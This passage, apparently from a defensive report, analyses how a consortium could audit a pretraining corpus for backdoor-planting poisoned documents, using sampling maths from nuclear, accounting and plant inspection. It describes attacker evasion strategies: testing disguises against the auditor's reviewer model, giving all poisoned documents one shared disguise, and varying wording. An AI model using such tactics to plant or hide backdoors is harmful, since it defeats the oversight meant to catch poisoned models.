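Accountants rely on the same fact. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1983), a guide from the US accountants' professional body, describes discovery sampling as the ordinary test of an internal control, with the expected fault rate set to zero. An auditor who wants to rule out a 2% fault rate with 95% confidence examines 149 items. According to the guide, any population above 5,000 items can generally be treated as infinite.

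The same holds for much larger populations. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* calculates sample sizes for checking nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where checks of the most sensitive category must have a 95% chance of detecting a 3% defect rate. The required sample is 63 items for a population of 100 and 94 for 1,000. It reaches 99 at about 14,000 items and is still 99 at 10 million.

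It is easy to see why. If 3% of items are defective, each draw has a 3% chance of finding a defect whether the store holds 14,000 items or 10 million. With a fixed number of defects, that chance falls as the store grows. Applied to a corpus at 95% confidence, the two assumptions give very different samples:

| Documents in the corpus | To read if 1% are poisoned | To read if 0.1% are poisoned | To read if 250 are poisoned |
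|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 299 | 2,990 | 11,900 |
| 100 million | 299 | 2,995 | 1.19 million |
| 10 billion | 299 | 2,995 | 119 million |
| 1 trillion | 299 | 2,995 | 11.9 billion |

In the last column the auditor always reads 1.19% of the corpus, so the number of documents inspected grows in proportion to corpus size. Karamuk and colleagues show the same pattern on a smaller scale. A 10% sample finds at least one of ten bad items with probability 0.653 when there are 1,000 items and 0.651 when there are 10,000.

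Plant-health inspectors face the same choice between these two ways of planning. NAPPO notes that they commonly check 2% of the units in a consignment, and compares this with a sample calculated to detect a 0.5% infestation rate. Checking 2% has only a 9.5% chance of detecting that rate in a consignment of 1,000 units, but a 63% chance at 10,000 and almost 100% at 100,000. The calculated sample keeps the chance at 95% across these sizes and grows only from 450 units to 596. If the inspector instead wants to detect an absolute number of infested units, checking a constant share gives the same confidence at every consignment size.

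The Los Alamos rule calls for 99 checks whether a store holds 14,000 items or 10 million, but 3% is 420 items in the first case and 300,000 in the second. The amount of material a thief needs does not depend on the size of the store. The IAEA formula starts from that amount, so the sample it requires grows with the store. If the fuel plant had 24,000 items instead of 12,000, the inspector would have to check 940 to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms.

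A backdoor that requires a near-constant number of documents puts the consortium in the IAEA's position. If an auditor followed the accountants' advice and treated 10 billion documents as an infinite population, they would read 2,995 documents, enough to rule out a 0.1% poisoning rate. Their chance of drawing any of the 250 poisoned documents would be about 1 in 13,000.

### How long until the first poisoned document

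The sample sizes above are maximums, because an auditor who reads documents in random order can stop at the first poisoned one. On average it turns up at position

(N + 1)/(K + 1)

The formula can be derived by placing the whole corpus in a random order. The K poisoned documents split the clean ones into K + 1 stretches, with one before the first poisoned document, one after the last, and the rest in between. By symmetry, each stretch contains (N − K)/(K + 1) clean documents on average. The first poisoned document comes right after the first stretch, so its expected position is (N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1).

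In the running example, an audit must inspect about 39.8 million documents on average to find the first poisoned one. Half of all audits would find one within 27.7 million documents, but a few take much longer and raise the average. About 5% would inspect more than 119 million without finding any. In GAO's small example, the first bad item turns up after 83.5 items on average, although the full sample is 225.

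An auditor who sets a limit of 119 million documents but stops at the first poisoned one would read about 38 million on average if the corpus held 250 poisoned documents. If the corpus held none, the auditor would have to read all 119 million.

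## What if a reviewer reads a poisoned document and does not recognise it?

The figure of 119 million documents holds only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned document in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would have to read about 238 million documents to have the same 95% chance of finding one. If one disguise hides all 250 poisoned documents from the reviewer, the audit will find nothing even if it covers the whole corpus.

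### Drawing a document and recognising it

An audit succeeds only if the sample contains a poisoned document and the reviewer recognises it. Nuclear inspectors call the chances of these two events the selection probability and the identification probability. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022), inspectors need to understand both thoroughly to work out the chance of detecting a theft.

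Plant-health inspectors can also miss a pest in an item they examine. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard issued under the International Plant Protection Convention, uses "efficacy of detection" for the chance that inspecting an infested item will reveal the pest. Inspectors should not generally assume that this is 100%, because some pests are hard to see, some infected plants show no symptoms, and people make mistakes. The standard allows them to calculate the sample size with a lower figure, such as 80%.

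In an audit of training data, the equivalent is the recognition rate, s, which is the chance that a reviewer who reads a poisoned document flags it. The reviewer can be a person or a language model.

Accountants count a failure to recognise a fault as nonsampling risk, and the PCAOB warns that it can make an audit ineffective even if the auditor examines every item. Nonsampling risk also includes choosing a procedure that cannot reveal the fault. For example, an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm their recorded debts will not learn about unrecorded ones. The PCAOB believes good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That is harder to believe for poisoned documents, because nobody can tell a reviewer in advance what an attacker's document will look like, whereas an accountant knows what a valid invoice should contain.

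### If the reviewer misses documents independently

The simplest assumption is that the reviewer has the same chance of recognising each poisoned document, and that missing one does not make them more likely to miss another.

Each poisoned document has a chance f of entering the sample and then a chance s of being recognised, so it gives the auditor a find with probability fs. It escapes with probability 1 − fs. All K documents escape with probability (1 − fs)^K, which gives

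P = 1 − (1 − fs)^K

This is the power formula with fs in place of f. The auditor can therefore make up for a low recognition rate s by dividing the original sampling fraction by s. For 95% confidence and 250 poisoned documents, the original fraction was 1.19%. If s is 0.8, the auditor needs to read 1.49% of the corpus, or 149 million documents. If s is 0.5, the figure is 2.4%, or 238 million. If s is 0.1, it is 11.9%, or about 1.2 billion.

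When s is below about 1.2%, no sample is large enough. A reviewer who recognises one poisoned document in a hundred would have only a 92% chance of finding one, even after reading all 10 billion documents.

Except in that extreme case, a weak reviewer is still useful, though the audit has to sample more documents. The reviewer can miss most of the 250 poisoned documents, because the audit needs to find only one.

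### If all the documents share a disguise

The assumption that the reviewer's misses are independent fails if the same feature hides every poisoned document. Suppose all 250 read like routine notes on software changes, which the reviewer has no reason to suspect. The reviewer will miss all of them for the same reason, however many the sample contains. Similarly, inspecting more plants does not help if the infected ones show no symptoms.

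In the purest version, the reviewer either sees through the disguise and recognises every document, or doesn't and recognises none. Let q be the chance that the reviewer can see through it. The audit then needs a recognisable disguise and at least one poisoned document in the sample:

P = q × [1 − (1 − f)^K]

The part in brackets approaches 100% as the sample grows, so P approaches q but can never exceed it. If there is a 50% chance that the disguise works, reading more documents cannot raise the detection probability above 50%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence needs a q above 95%, and even with a q of 97% must read 154 million documents.

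This table compares the two cases for 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion. In the independent case, the recognition rate is s, the reviewer's chance of recognising each document. In the shared case, it is q, the chance of recognising all of them.

| Recognition rate | 119 million read, independent misses | 119 million read, shared misses | Whole corpus read, independent misses | Whole corpus read, shared misses |
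|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 93% | 86% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% | 48% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 10% | almost 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Most real disguises probably fall between these cases. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of documents with one kind of disguise and 10% with another, and the attacker is equally likely to have used either, so the average recognition rate is 50%. After reading 238 million documents, the auditor has a 72% chance of recognising at least one poisoned document, compared with 95% if the misses are independent and 50% if they are fully shared.

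For a given average recognition rate, any uncertainty about the true rate lowers the detection probability. This probability rises steeply at first as recognition improves and then levels off, so a rate above the average raises it less than a rate equally far below the average lowers it. The formula for independent misses therefore gives the highest detection probability possible for that average rate.

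### Which case fits a deliberate poisoner

Treating misses as independent is reasonable when the faults are accidental. If a corpus contains scattered copies of private medical records, for instance, some will be more obvious than others, and a tired reviewer will miss a few more or less at random.

Deliberate poisoning is different, mainly because one person or team designs all the documents for a single purpose and can test the disguise before using it. If the auditor uses a commercially available language model as the reviewer, the attacker can test drafts on the same model and rewrite them until it no longer flags them. A consortium member may even know which model the auditor will use. An attacker who tests drafts this way puts documents in the corpus because the reviewer misses them.

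An attacker who wants to avoid any find also has good reason to use only the best disguise, because each additional one gives the reviewer another chance to notice something. Suppose the attacker used five disguises for 50 documents each, and the reviewer had an independent 50% chance of seeing through each disguise. The reviewer would then have a 72% chance of finding a poisoned document in a sample of 119 million, compared with 48% if all 250 documents shared one disguise.

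Some misses will still be independent, even when a careful adversary wrote the documents. Hu and colleagues used software notes that share no template, and an attacker who has a model write 250 different notes may well produce a few clumsy ones. The auditor needs only one of those to turn up in the sample. Human reviewers also perform better on some days than others.

A member worried about another state should plan on the assumption that misses are shared. If the auditor assumes they are independent and they turn out to be shared, the report will state a confidence of 95% when the true figure might be 50%. If the auditor assumes they are shared and they turn out to be independent, the audit will give more confidence than planned.

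The two cases also call for spending money differently. Suppose a reviewer with a 50% recognition rate has read 119 million documents. The auditor can pay that reviewer to read another 119 million, or pay a second reviewer to reread the first 119 million and follow up anything either reviewer flags. Suppose the second reviewer also has a 50% recognition rate but works differently enough that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated.

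| How the auditor spends the money | Independent misses | Shared disguise |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 119 million documents | 78% | 48% |
| One reviewer, 238 million documents | 95% | 50% |
| Two different reviewers, the same 119 million documents | 89% | 71% |

When the poisoned documents share a disguise, doubling the sample adds about two percentage points, while a second reviewer adds about 24. The second reviewer has to be really different from the first, because another copy of the same model would probably miss the same documents.

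### False alarms

Reviewers also flag clean documents, and with poison this rare, false alarms will greatly outnumber real finds.

If the reviewer wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, a sample of 119 million documents would produce about 119,000 false alarms. The sample would contain, on average, 1.19% of the 250 poisoned documents, or about three. Even if the reviewer recognised all three, only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned.

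A larger sample doesn't improve this ratio, because real finds and false alarms grow in proportion. The ratio depends on the density of the poison, the false-alarm rate and the recognition rate. For half of the flags to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 40 million, or three in the entire sample. A low recognition rate worsens the ratio. At s = 0.5, the auditor reads 238 million documents and gets about 238,000 false alarms for the same three real finds.

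Rereading 119,000 flagged documents at three minutes each would take one person about three working years. Investigating them properly would take longer, since someone may have to trace where a document came from or find out what a suspicious command does. At an hour each, that would take about 60 working years.

False alarms also cause political problems in a consortium. Contributor A supplied half of the corpus, so if false alarms are spread evenly, about 60,000 of them would concern A's documents whether or not A did anything wrong. The auditor cannot treat each flag as an accusation, so the consortium needs a way to dismiss nearly all flags before any member hears about them.

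### Adding a second review

The usual solution is to have a cheap reviewer read the whole sample and a more careful one read only what the first flags. Nuclear inspectors do something similar. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes how a sampling plan can combine cheap measurements that leave the material intact with high-precision laboratory analysis to reach the required detection probability at the lowest cost.

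The disadvantage is that a poisoned document now has to get the attention of both reviewers. If the first recognises a share s₁ of poisoned documents, and the second recognises a share s₂ of those that the first passes on, the combined recognition rate is

s = s₁ × s₂

Suppose a first reviewer recognises 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. A second reviewer checks the flagged documents, recognising 80% of the poisoned ones and wrongly keeping 1% of the clean ones. Together they recognise 72% of poisoned documents, so if misses are independent, the auditor has to read 165 million documents for 95% confidence, compared with 119 million if recognition were perfect. The first reviewer flags about 165,000 clean documents, and the second keeps about 1,650 of them, which one person could reread in about 83 hours.

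That is a good trade, but it gets worse quickly if the reviewers miss many poisoned documents. If each recognises half of the poisoned documents that reach it, the combined recognition rate is 25% and the required sample rises to 476 million documents.

The second reviewer's rates also have to come from the documents the first reviewer flagged, which are the hard cases. If both reviewers look for the same features, the second will agree with most of the first's flags, on poisoned documents and false alarms alike. A reviewer that works differently will remove more false alarms but may also reject more poisoned documents.

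O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered pretraining data in two stages to remove biology documents that might help somebody make a weapon. The first stage flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which caught 8.42% of all documents. The second stage was a small language model they had trained to judge the flagged documents. At its most lenient setting, only 0.94% of all documents remained flagged, about a ninth as many. O'Brien and colleagues note that the second stage reduces false positives but increases misses.

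A library search for printed music shows the same pattern with a much rarer target. In *DEMUN* (2026), a quick filter processed 4 million scanned images and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. Music was about 40 times as common among the flagged images as in the whole collection, but a slower second stage still had to reject more than 98% of them. The filter may also have missed some music, so the collection may contain more than those 1,500 images. Poisoned documents in the running example are about 15,000 times rarer than music was in that collection. If the first reviewer had the music filter's false-alarm rate of 2.5%, a sample of 119 million documents would produce about 3 million false alarms.

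Filtering a corpus this way is also easier than reviewing it for an audit. Someone cleaning a corpus can delete every flagged document, because losing 1% of the text hardly matters. The auditor has to decide whether a flag is real, because the worried member wants to know whether another state has poisoned the corpus.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published how often human or model reviewers recognise poisoned documents in pretraining text, so the values of s and q used so far are only illustrations. Existing measurements cover images, fine-tuning data and the subject matter of pretraining documents, but each differs from the auditor's problem in an important way.

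#### People inspecting images

The largest test of human reviewers, reported in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), used images. Researchers gave 48 experts from three data-labelling companies one poisoned set each to inspect. When the attacker had only mislabelled images, the experts caught 91.67% of the poisoned ones. In the worst settings, they missed 85% or more.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that the experts missed over 86% of poisoned pictures when the attacker altered them slightly and left the labels correct. Han and colleagues describe this as close to chance. An auditor who took the remaining 14% as the recognition rate would need to sample about 850 million documents. But if the experts flagged clean pictures about as often as poisoned ones, they weren't recognising the poison, and their flags would be no use to an auditor.

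The recognition rate in this experiment depended heavily on the kind of disguise. A rate that varies by disguise fits the shared case better than a fixed rate, because an auditor who does not know which disguise the attacker chose cannot know which rate applies. An attacker would naturally choose the kind that people miss.

#### Models reading fine-tuning data

Language models are much cheaper than people, so any audit of millions of documents will depend on them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a language model as an auditor on the kind of poisoning a member state might worry about. They trained models to secretly favour a particular politician, using poisoned conversations mixed with ordinary ones. They then had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mix from 1 to 5, where 5 meant very concerning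 as training data.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger regard this as a success, and for their purpose it is, because the reviewer didn't know what to look for and a single flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But the reviewer also raised two false alarms in each sample, and these made up a larger share of the flags as the poison became rarer. Across the three samples, that is six false alarms in roughly 280 clean conversations, or about 2%. At that rate, a sample of 119 million documents would produce about 2.6 million false alarms.

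Lamerton and Roger do not report how many poisoned conversations the reviewer missed. The three samples should have contained about 22, and nine got the top rating, which suggests a recognition rate of around 40%. With counts this small, the true rate could easily be 25% or 60%. This estimate is also weak evidence of how often a reviewer would recognise poisoned prose documents in a pretraining corpus, which may be written to look dull. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might craft data that evades this kind of monitoring entirely.

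Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, set a harder test using eight attacks in which each training example looks harmless on its own, so ordinary content filters find nothing. In one of them, the harmful examples are written in a cipher. A model acting as auditor could look at examples one at a time and then had to rate how dangerous the whole dataset was. Egler and colleagues also included five harmless datasets to measure false alarms, and audited each dataset 20 times.

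| False-alarm rate on harmless datasets | Harmful datasets detected from the data alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 23.1% |
| 5% | 43.1% |

These are rates for whole datasets, so they cannot be used as s in the formulas. They are more like the chance q that an auditor recognises a given attack. If q were 23%, the consortium would have at most a 23% chance of catching the poisoner, however many documents it sampled. The detection rate rose to 56.2% at 1% false alarms when the auditor could use every available tool, including questioning the trained model. A consortium that audits the text before training has no trained model to question.

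If the harm lies in a pattern across many poisoned documents, a reviewer cannot find it by judging each one separately. Accountants have a similar problem with debts left out of the books, which they cannot find by checking the recorded entries.

#### Models sorting pretraining text by subject

The best results on real pretraining text come from filters that flag documents by subject. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught about 98% of the unwanted biology papers in their tests, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a whole-document classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of unwanted documents caught with the share of flags that are correct.

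The 98% figure is not a recognition rate for poison, because a paper about viruses has to mention viruses, whereas a poisoned software note can use the same vocabulary as thousands of legitimate ones. These tests also contained far more unwanted documents than a real corpus would. In those by O'Brien and colleagues, about a third of the documents were on the unwanted subject.

#### Testing the reviewer with planted documents

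An auditor can measure how often a reviewer recognises poisoned documents by writing some, mixing them into the documents the reviewer reads, and removing them before training. If the auditor plants 59 documents and the reviewer flags them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the reviewer recognises more than 95% of documents of that kind, because a reviewer who recognised exactly 95% would flag all 59 less than 5% of the time.

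This test takes little effort, and no audit should rely on a recognition rate without it. But it measures s only for disguises that the auditor thought of, and it cannot measure q for an attacker who has thought of a better one. The auditor therefore still has to estimate q by judgment and say so in the report. The test is most useful when the reviewer misses most of the planted notes, because the auditor then knows before reviewing the sample that a clean result would mean very little.

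### From the first find to the rest

Finding one poisoned document is enough to stop training, but the consortium will want to find the others, partly to learn which contributor they came from. An auditor who keeps sampling at random would read another 40 million documents on average before finding a second. Using the first one to guide the search would be quicker.

Han and colleagues tested this idea on images. They gave a program 22 images, two poisoned and twenty clean, that they assumed an expert had checked. The program had learned to judge similarity from a separate set of images. It compared every other image in the collection with these 22 and removed any that resembled the poisoned examples more than the clean ones.

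On a standard collection of 50,000 small images with 500 poisoned ones, the program found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average in each of nine settings across three types of attack. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. On a second collection, with 100,000 images and 250 poisoned, it found only 126. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class of picture, the program needed about five poisoned examples to do comparably well, and it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

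Two confirmed cases can therefore help an auditor find many others, but in a large corpus there would also be many false alarms. The program wrongly removed between 0.5% and 1% of the clean images in the first collection and about 0.06% in the second. Even 0.06% of 10 billion documents is 6 million. At that rate, searching only the 200 million documents from contributor E would still produce about 120,000 false alarms. Han and colleagues have not tested the method on text, and they say other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation.

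With text, the auditor may have the simpler option of searching for wording that the poisoned documents share. Every poisoned document in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained the same trigger phrase, so an ordinary text search for it would find all 250. The software notes of Hu and colleagues vary much more, but they have to link the same kind of file path to the same command, so searching for either would probably find most of them.

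An attacker can make this harder by varying the documents. Han and colleagues say that more varied poison would undermine their method too, though each poisoned example might then be less effective. They have not tested this. But the more the documents differ, the more likely the reviewer is to recognise at least one of them in the first place.

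## Does sampling each contributor or source separately catch more?

The auditor could sample each contributor's documents separately instead of drawing from the whole corpus at once. In the running example, this would save only about six documents out of 119 million, even though one member probably planted all the poison. Separate samples are still useful because they let the auditor make a statement about each contributor and let a member leave out data it already trusts. Sampling by file or by website is riskier and can make an audit almost worthless.

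The figures below again assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document, except where a lower rate is given.

### The same fraction of everyone's data

A stratum is a part of the corpus that the auditor samples separately, such as one contributor's documents. Stratified sampling means sampling every stratum, and proportional allocation means reading the same fraction of each.

Suppose contributor i supplies Nᵢ documents and the auditor reads a fraction fᵢ of them. If that contributor planted all K poisoned documents, the detection probability is

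Pᵢ = 1 − (1 − fᵢ)^K

The auditor does not know which contributor to worry about, so the figure that matters is the lowest of the five. That depends on the smallest fᵢ. The sampling fraction for the whole corpus, f, is an average of the five fractions, weighted by how much each member supplied:

f = (N₁/N)f₁ + (N₂/N)f₂ + … + (N₅/N)f₅

If an auditor can read only a fraction f of the corpus, reading more than f of one contributor's data means reading less than f of another's, which weakens the audit against the second contributor. The worst-case detection probability is therefore highest when the auditor reads the same fraction of everyone's data (fᵢ = f), which gives 1 − (1 − f)^K. Uniform sampling of the whole corpus gives the same result.

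Under the exact hypergeometric calculation, each separate sample can be about one and a half documents smaller than this formula gives. That reduction applies once to a single sample of the whole corpus and five times to five separate samples, which accounts for the difference of six documents.

An auditor might instead read the same number of documents from each contributor, which can seem fairer. The table divides 119 million documents both ways and shows each contributor's chance of being caught if it planted all 250 poisoned documents.

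| Contributor | Equal fractions: documents read | Chance of detection | Equal numbers: documents read | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5.0 billion) | 59.6 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 70% |
| B (2.5 billion) | 29.8 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 91% |
| C (1.5 billion) | 17.9 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 98% |
| D (0.8 billion) | 9.5 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 99.95% |
| E (0.2 billion) | 2.4 million | 95% | 23.8 million | almost 100% |

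If the auditor samples the same number of documents from each contributor, they read nearly 12% of E's documents but less than 0.5% of A's. Raising the chance of finding poison in A's documents back to 95% would take 59.6 million documents from each contributor, or 298 million in all.

Sampling the same number of documents from each member is the wrong rule here because 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant the backdoor, whether they are mixed with 200 million others or 5 billion. Equal samples would work if a dishonest member had to poison a fixed share of its own data, say 1%, because the sample needed would then be about 299 documents from each member, whatever its size.

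One objection to judging the audit by its worst case is that a lone dishonest member can't exploit a weak spot in another member's data. An auditor who thought each of the five contributors equally likely to cheat could shift some reading from A to the smaller members. This would raise the average chance of detection from 95% to about 96.5%, but lower the chance against A to about 91%. The gain is small and rests on a guess about who is likely to cheat, which is the subject of risk-weighted sampling. This shift also does nothing about colluding members or outsiders, who can choose where to put their documents.

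### Why stratifying has a better reputation elsewhere

Stratified sampling is popular because it is very good for estimating totals, which is a different job from finding rare documents. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) discusses audits of claims by healthcare providers in California, where the auditor wants to know the total amount overpaid. Grouping the claims by size can greatly reduce the sample needed for a given margin of error, because estimates vary less when the sample has the right mix of large and small claims.

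Survey statisticians also choose the size of each stratum's sample to make the estimate as precise as possible. The usual method is Neyman allocation, which takes more items from strata that are large or whose values vary a lot. *Integer programming formulations applied to optimal allocation in stratified sampling* describes it as a simple formula for estimating one total or average.

None of this applies to a search for 250 documents in 10 billion, because the auditor is not estimating anything. Norris also cites work which found that stratifying with proportional allocation helps most when errors are common, and in the running example only one document in 40 million is poisoned.

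### What separate samples are good for

The first benefit of sampling each contributor separately is a guarantee about each one. After sampling the same fraction of every member's documents, the auditor can report that if any one member had planted 250 documents, the audit would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor checks each member in proportion to what it supplied, a rule that is easy to defend in negotiations.

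A uniform sample of 119 million documents would give nearly the same result by chance, with about 2.4 million of E's documents, give or take 3,000. Chance matters more in small samples. A uniform sample of 1,000 documents would contain about 20 of E's on average, but could easily contain 11 or 29. If it contained only 11, other contributors could reasonably ask why E was checked so lightly.

Separate samples also tie a find to a contributor, though a uniform sample would do the same if the auditor kept a record of who supplied each document. Knowing the contributor makes the follow-up search much shorter. Suppose the auditor finds a poisoned document in E's data and E planted all 250. The auditor would find a second after sampling about 800,000 more of E's documents on average, compared with 40 million if the search continued across the whole corpus. If A had planted them instead, the average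 would be about 20 million of A's documents.

Finding poisoned text in E's data still does not prove that E put it there. If other members crawled the same website, their data may contain it too.

Finally, a member that trusts its own documents can leave them out of the sample. Member A supplied half of the corpus, so it only has to sample the other half and needs to read half as many documents. This table shows how many documents each member would need to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document if the other members' data contained 250.

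| Member running the audit | Documents from other members | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 billion | 59.6 million |
| B | 7.5 billion | 89.3 million |
| C | 8.5 billion | 101 million |
| D | 9.2 billion | 110 million |
| E | 9.8 billion | 117 million |

The largest contributor, which is probably also the richest, gets most of the saving in reading. E has to read almost as much as if it had supplied nothing. If all five ran their own audits, they would read 476 million documents in total, four times the 119 million needed for a joint audit. A joint audit is a much better choice if all five trust whoever runs it.

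A member should be careful about which sources it counts as trusted. It knows whether its own government planted anything, but not whether a stranger left poisoned comments on the websites it crawled. Digitised archives and public records are therefore safer to leave out of the sampling than a web crawl.

### Two contributors working together

Suppose two members collude and plant 125 documents each. With equal fractions, the chance that the audit misses all of A's is (1 − f)^125, and the chance that it misses all of B's is the same. The chance of missing both lots is

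(1 − f)^125 × (1 − f)^125 = (1 − f)^250

This is the same 5% as before. It makes no difference how the colluders divide the documents, or how many members join in.

The nuclear inspectors' manual contains a more general version of this argument. The IAEA groups the items in a plant into strata of similar material, and samples each one heavily enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the theft of the whole goal amount from that stratum alone. A thief would more likely take a little from several strata, so the manual covers that case too. The chance of missing the theft in any one stratum is then 0.05 raised to the power of the share of the goal amount taken from it. The shares add up to one, so multiplying these chances gives a 0.05 chance of missing the theft in every stratum.

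In one of the manual's examples, a thief takes 1,500 kilograms of uranium from five of a plant's seven strata. Sampling any one stratum has at most about a 70% chance of detecting the theft, but the chance of missing it in every stratum is 4.4%. This is slightly below 5% because the manual rounds each sample up to a whole number of items.

However, each colluder has only a 78% chance of being caught with a poisoned document, compared with 95% for a member acting alone. The audit exposes both colluders about 60% of the time and only one about 35% of the time, so the consortium may expel one culprit and go on trusting the other. If the members required two separate finds before accusing anyone, they would get them 80% of the time against a lone poisoner and 44% of the time against each of two colluders.

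#### When splitting does help

Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) show in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that a thief can sometimes lower the chance of detection by splitting a theft across strata. They calculate that chance as one minus the product of the chances of a miss in each stratum, then search for the split that makes it lowest. The result can never be higher than the chance of detection in the weakest stratum, because the thief could take everything from it. In their plutonium example, which has four strata, a theft confined to any one stratum has at least a 90.8% chance of being detected, but the best split they found for the thief lowers that to 84.6%.

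The corpus probably differs for two reasons. One is that the plutonium strata are tiny, with between 7 and 94 items each. In a small store, every extra falsified item makes a clean sample much less likely, so a thief does better by spreading them across stores. Suppose two stores have ten items each and the inspector checks five in each. A thief who falsifies four items in one store escapes detection 2.4% of the time, while one who falsifies two in each store escapes 4.9% of the time. Even the smallest stratum of the corpus has 200 million documents, so the same effect changes the chance of a miss there by a few parts in a million.

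The other reason is measurement error. Inspectors weigh and assay material with slightly inaccurate instruments, so a small shortage can be mistaken for instrument error, and a thief can keep each shortage small by spreading the loss over several strata. This does not work against a reviewer who recognises every poisoned document. If the reviewer can miss some, an attacker might do something similar by making each document milder and planting more of them.

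### Items of different sizes

The IAEA formula samples the same fraction of every stratum when all items weigh the same, and a larger fraction of the strata with heavier items when weights differ. At the plant with seven strata, it selects 3.9% of the 20-kilogram items and 1.0% of the 5-kilogram items, because a thief needs only a quarter as many of the heavier ones to steal the same amount.

The formula also assumes that all items in a stratum weigh the same. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the weights generally vary to some extent. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, study an operator who takes everything from as few items as possible.

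Long documents, like heavy items, need a higher sampling rate. If E's documents were long enough for 25 poisoned ones to suffice, the auditor would have to read 11.3% of them, compared with 1.19% of everyone else's. Splitting long documents into passages lets the auditor sample the same fraction from every contributor again.

### The contest between inspector and violator

The equal-fraction rule is a simple case of an inspection game. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define this as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation, and any violation by that party is strategic. They date the first models to the 1960s, when analysts were working out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Later work covered the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical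 weapons.

Some early models dealt with when to cheat. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) proposed a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover. As *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the other side can count the visits as they happen. Both sides then have to act at random, because a violator could avoid predictable visits and an inspector could time a visit to catch predictable cheating. A consortium that received its text in monthly instalments and audited only some of them would be in the inspector's position.

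An inspector of a finished corpus divides a fixed amount of effort among several places. The violator, who knows the inspector's plan, cheats in the place or combination of places where detection is least likely. The inspector therefore chooses the plan that makes this lowest chance of detection as high as possible, which game theorists call a minimax solution.

The IAEA's manual compares its own formula with this minimax solution. For the plant with seven strata, the minimax solution gives samples of 479 and 477 items in the two largest strata, where the formula gives 470 and 475. The other five samples are the same. The manual shows that the two formulas agree whenever the goal amount is a small part of the total, which it always is in a corpus. Avenhaus and Canty re-examined the agency's formula for stratified sampling in 1989, and Bevill and colleagues extended the calculation in 2021.

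According to the manual, the cost of inspection should not affect how the inspector divides the sample. Suppose E's documents are in a language that few reviewers read, so each one costs five times as much to check. The auditor should still read the same fraction of everyone's data, and lower that fraction for everyone if the budget won't cover it. Checking fewer of E's documents would pay for a little extra protection everywhere else, but it would make E's data the best place to hide poison.

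#### When the reviewer is worse at some data

The rule changes if the reviewer finds poison harder to recognise in some contributors' documents than in others'. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) describes a version of hide-and-seek in which each hiding place has its own capacity and its own chance that a search reveals what is there. In an audit, that chance is the recognition rate, s. If the reviewer's misses are independent, the auditor needs f × s to be the same for every contributor.

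If a reviewer recognises every poisoned document in the other languages but only half of those in E's, the chance of catching E falls to about 78% when the same fraction of each contributor's data is sampled. Doubling the fraction for E restores 95% and adds only 2.4 million documents to the sample, because E supplied so little. If the reviewer had the same trouble with A's documents, doubling A's fraction would add 60 million. Doubling works only if the reviewer misses each poisoned document independently, not if the documents share a disguise that the reviewer can't recognise.

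#### Spreading the effort or concentrating it

An auditor could spread the budget across all contributors or spend it all on one chosen at random, much as tax authorities often audit a few people thoroughly and leave the rest alone. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) studied this choice in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*. According to the summary in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspector with two parties to watch should spread the effort if each extra hour of inspection raises the chance of detection by less than the hour before, and should concentrate on one party chosen at random if each extra hour raises it by more.

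Each additional document sampled adds less to the chance of finding a poisoned one, as the formula 1 − (1 − f)^K shows. The first 28 million documents give a 50% chance, and the next 28 million add only 25 percentage points. Suppose one of five contributors supplied the poison. An auditor who picked one contributor at random and read 119 million of its documents would almost certainly find the poison if it were there, but would have only a one in five chance of picking the right contributor. Spreading the 119 million documents across all five gives a 95% chance of finding it.

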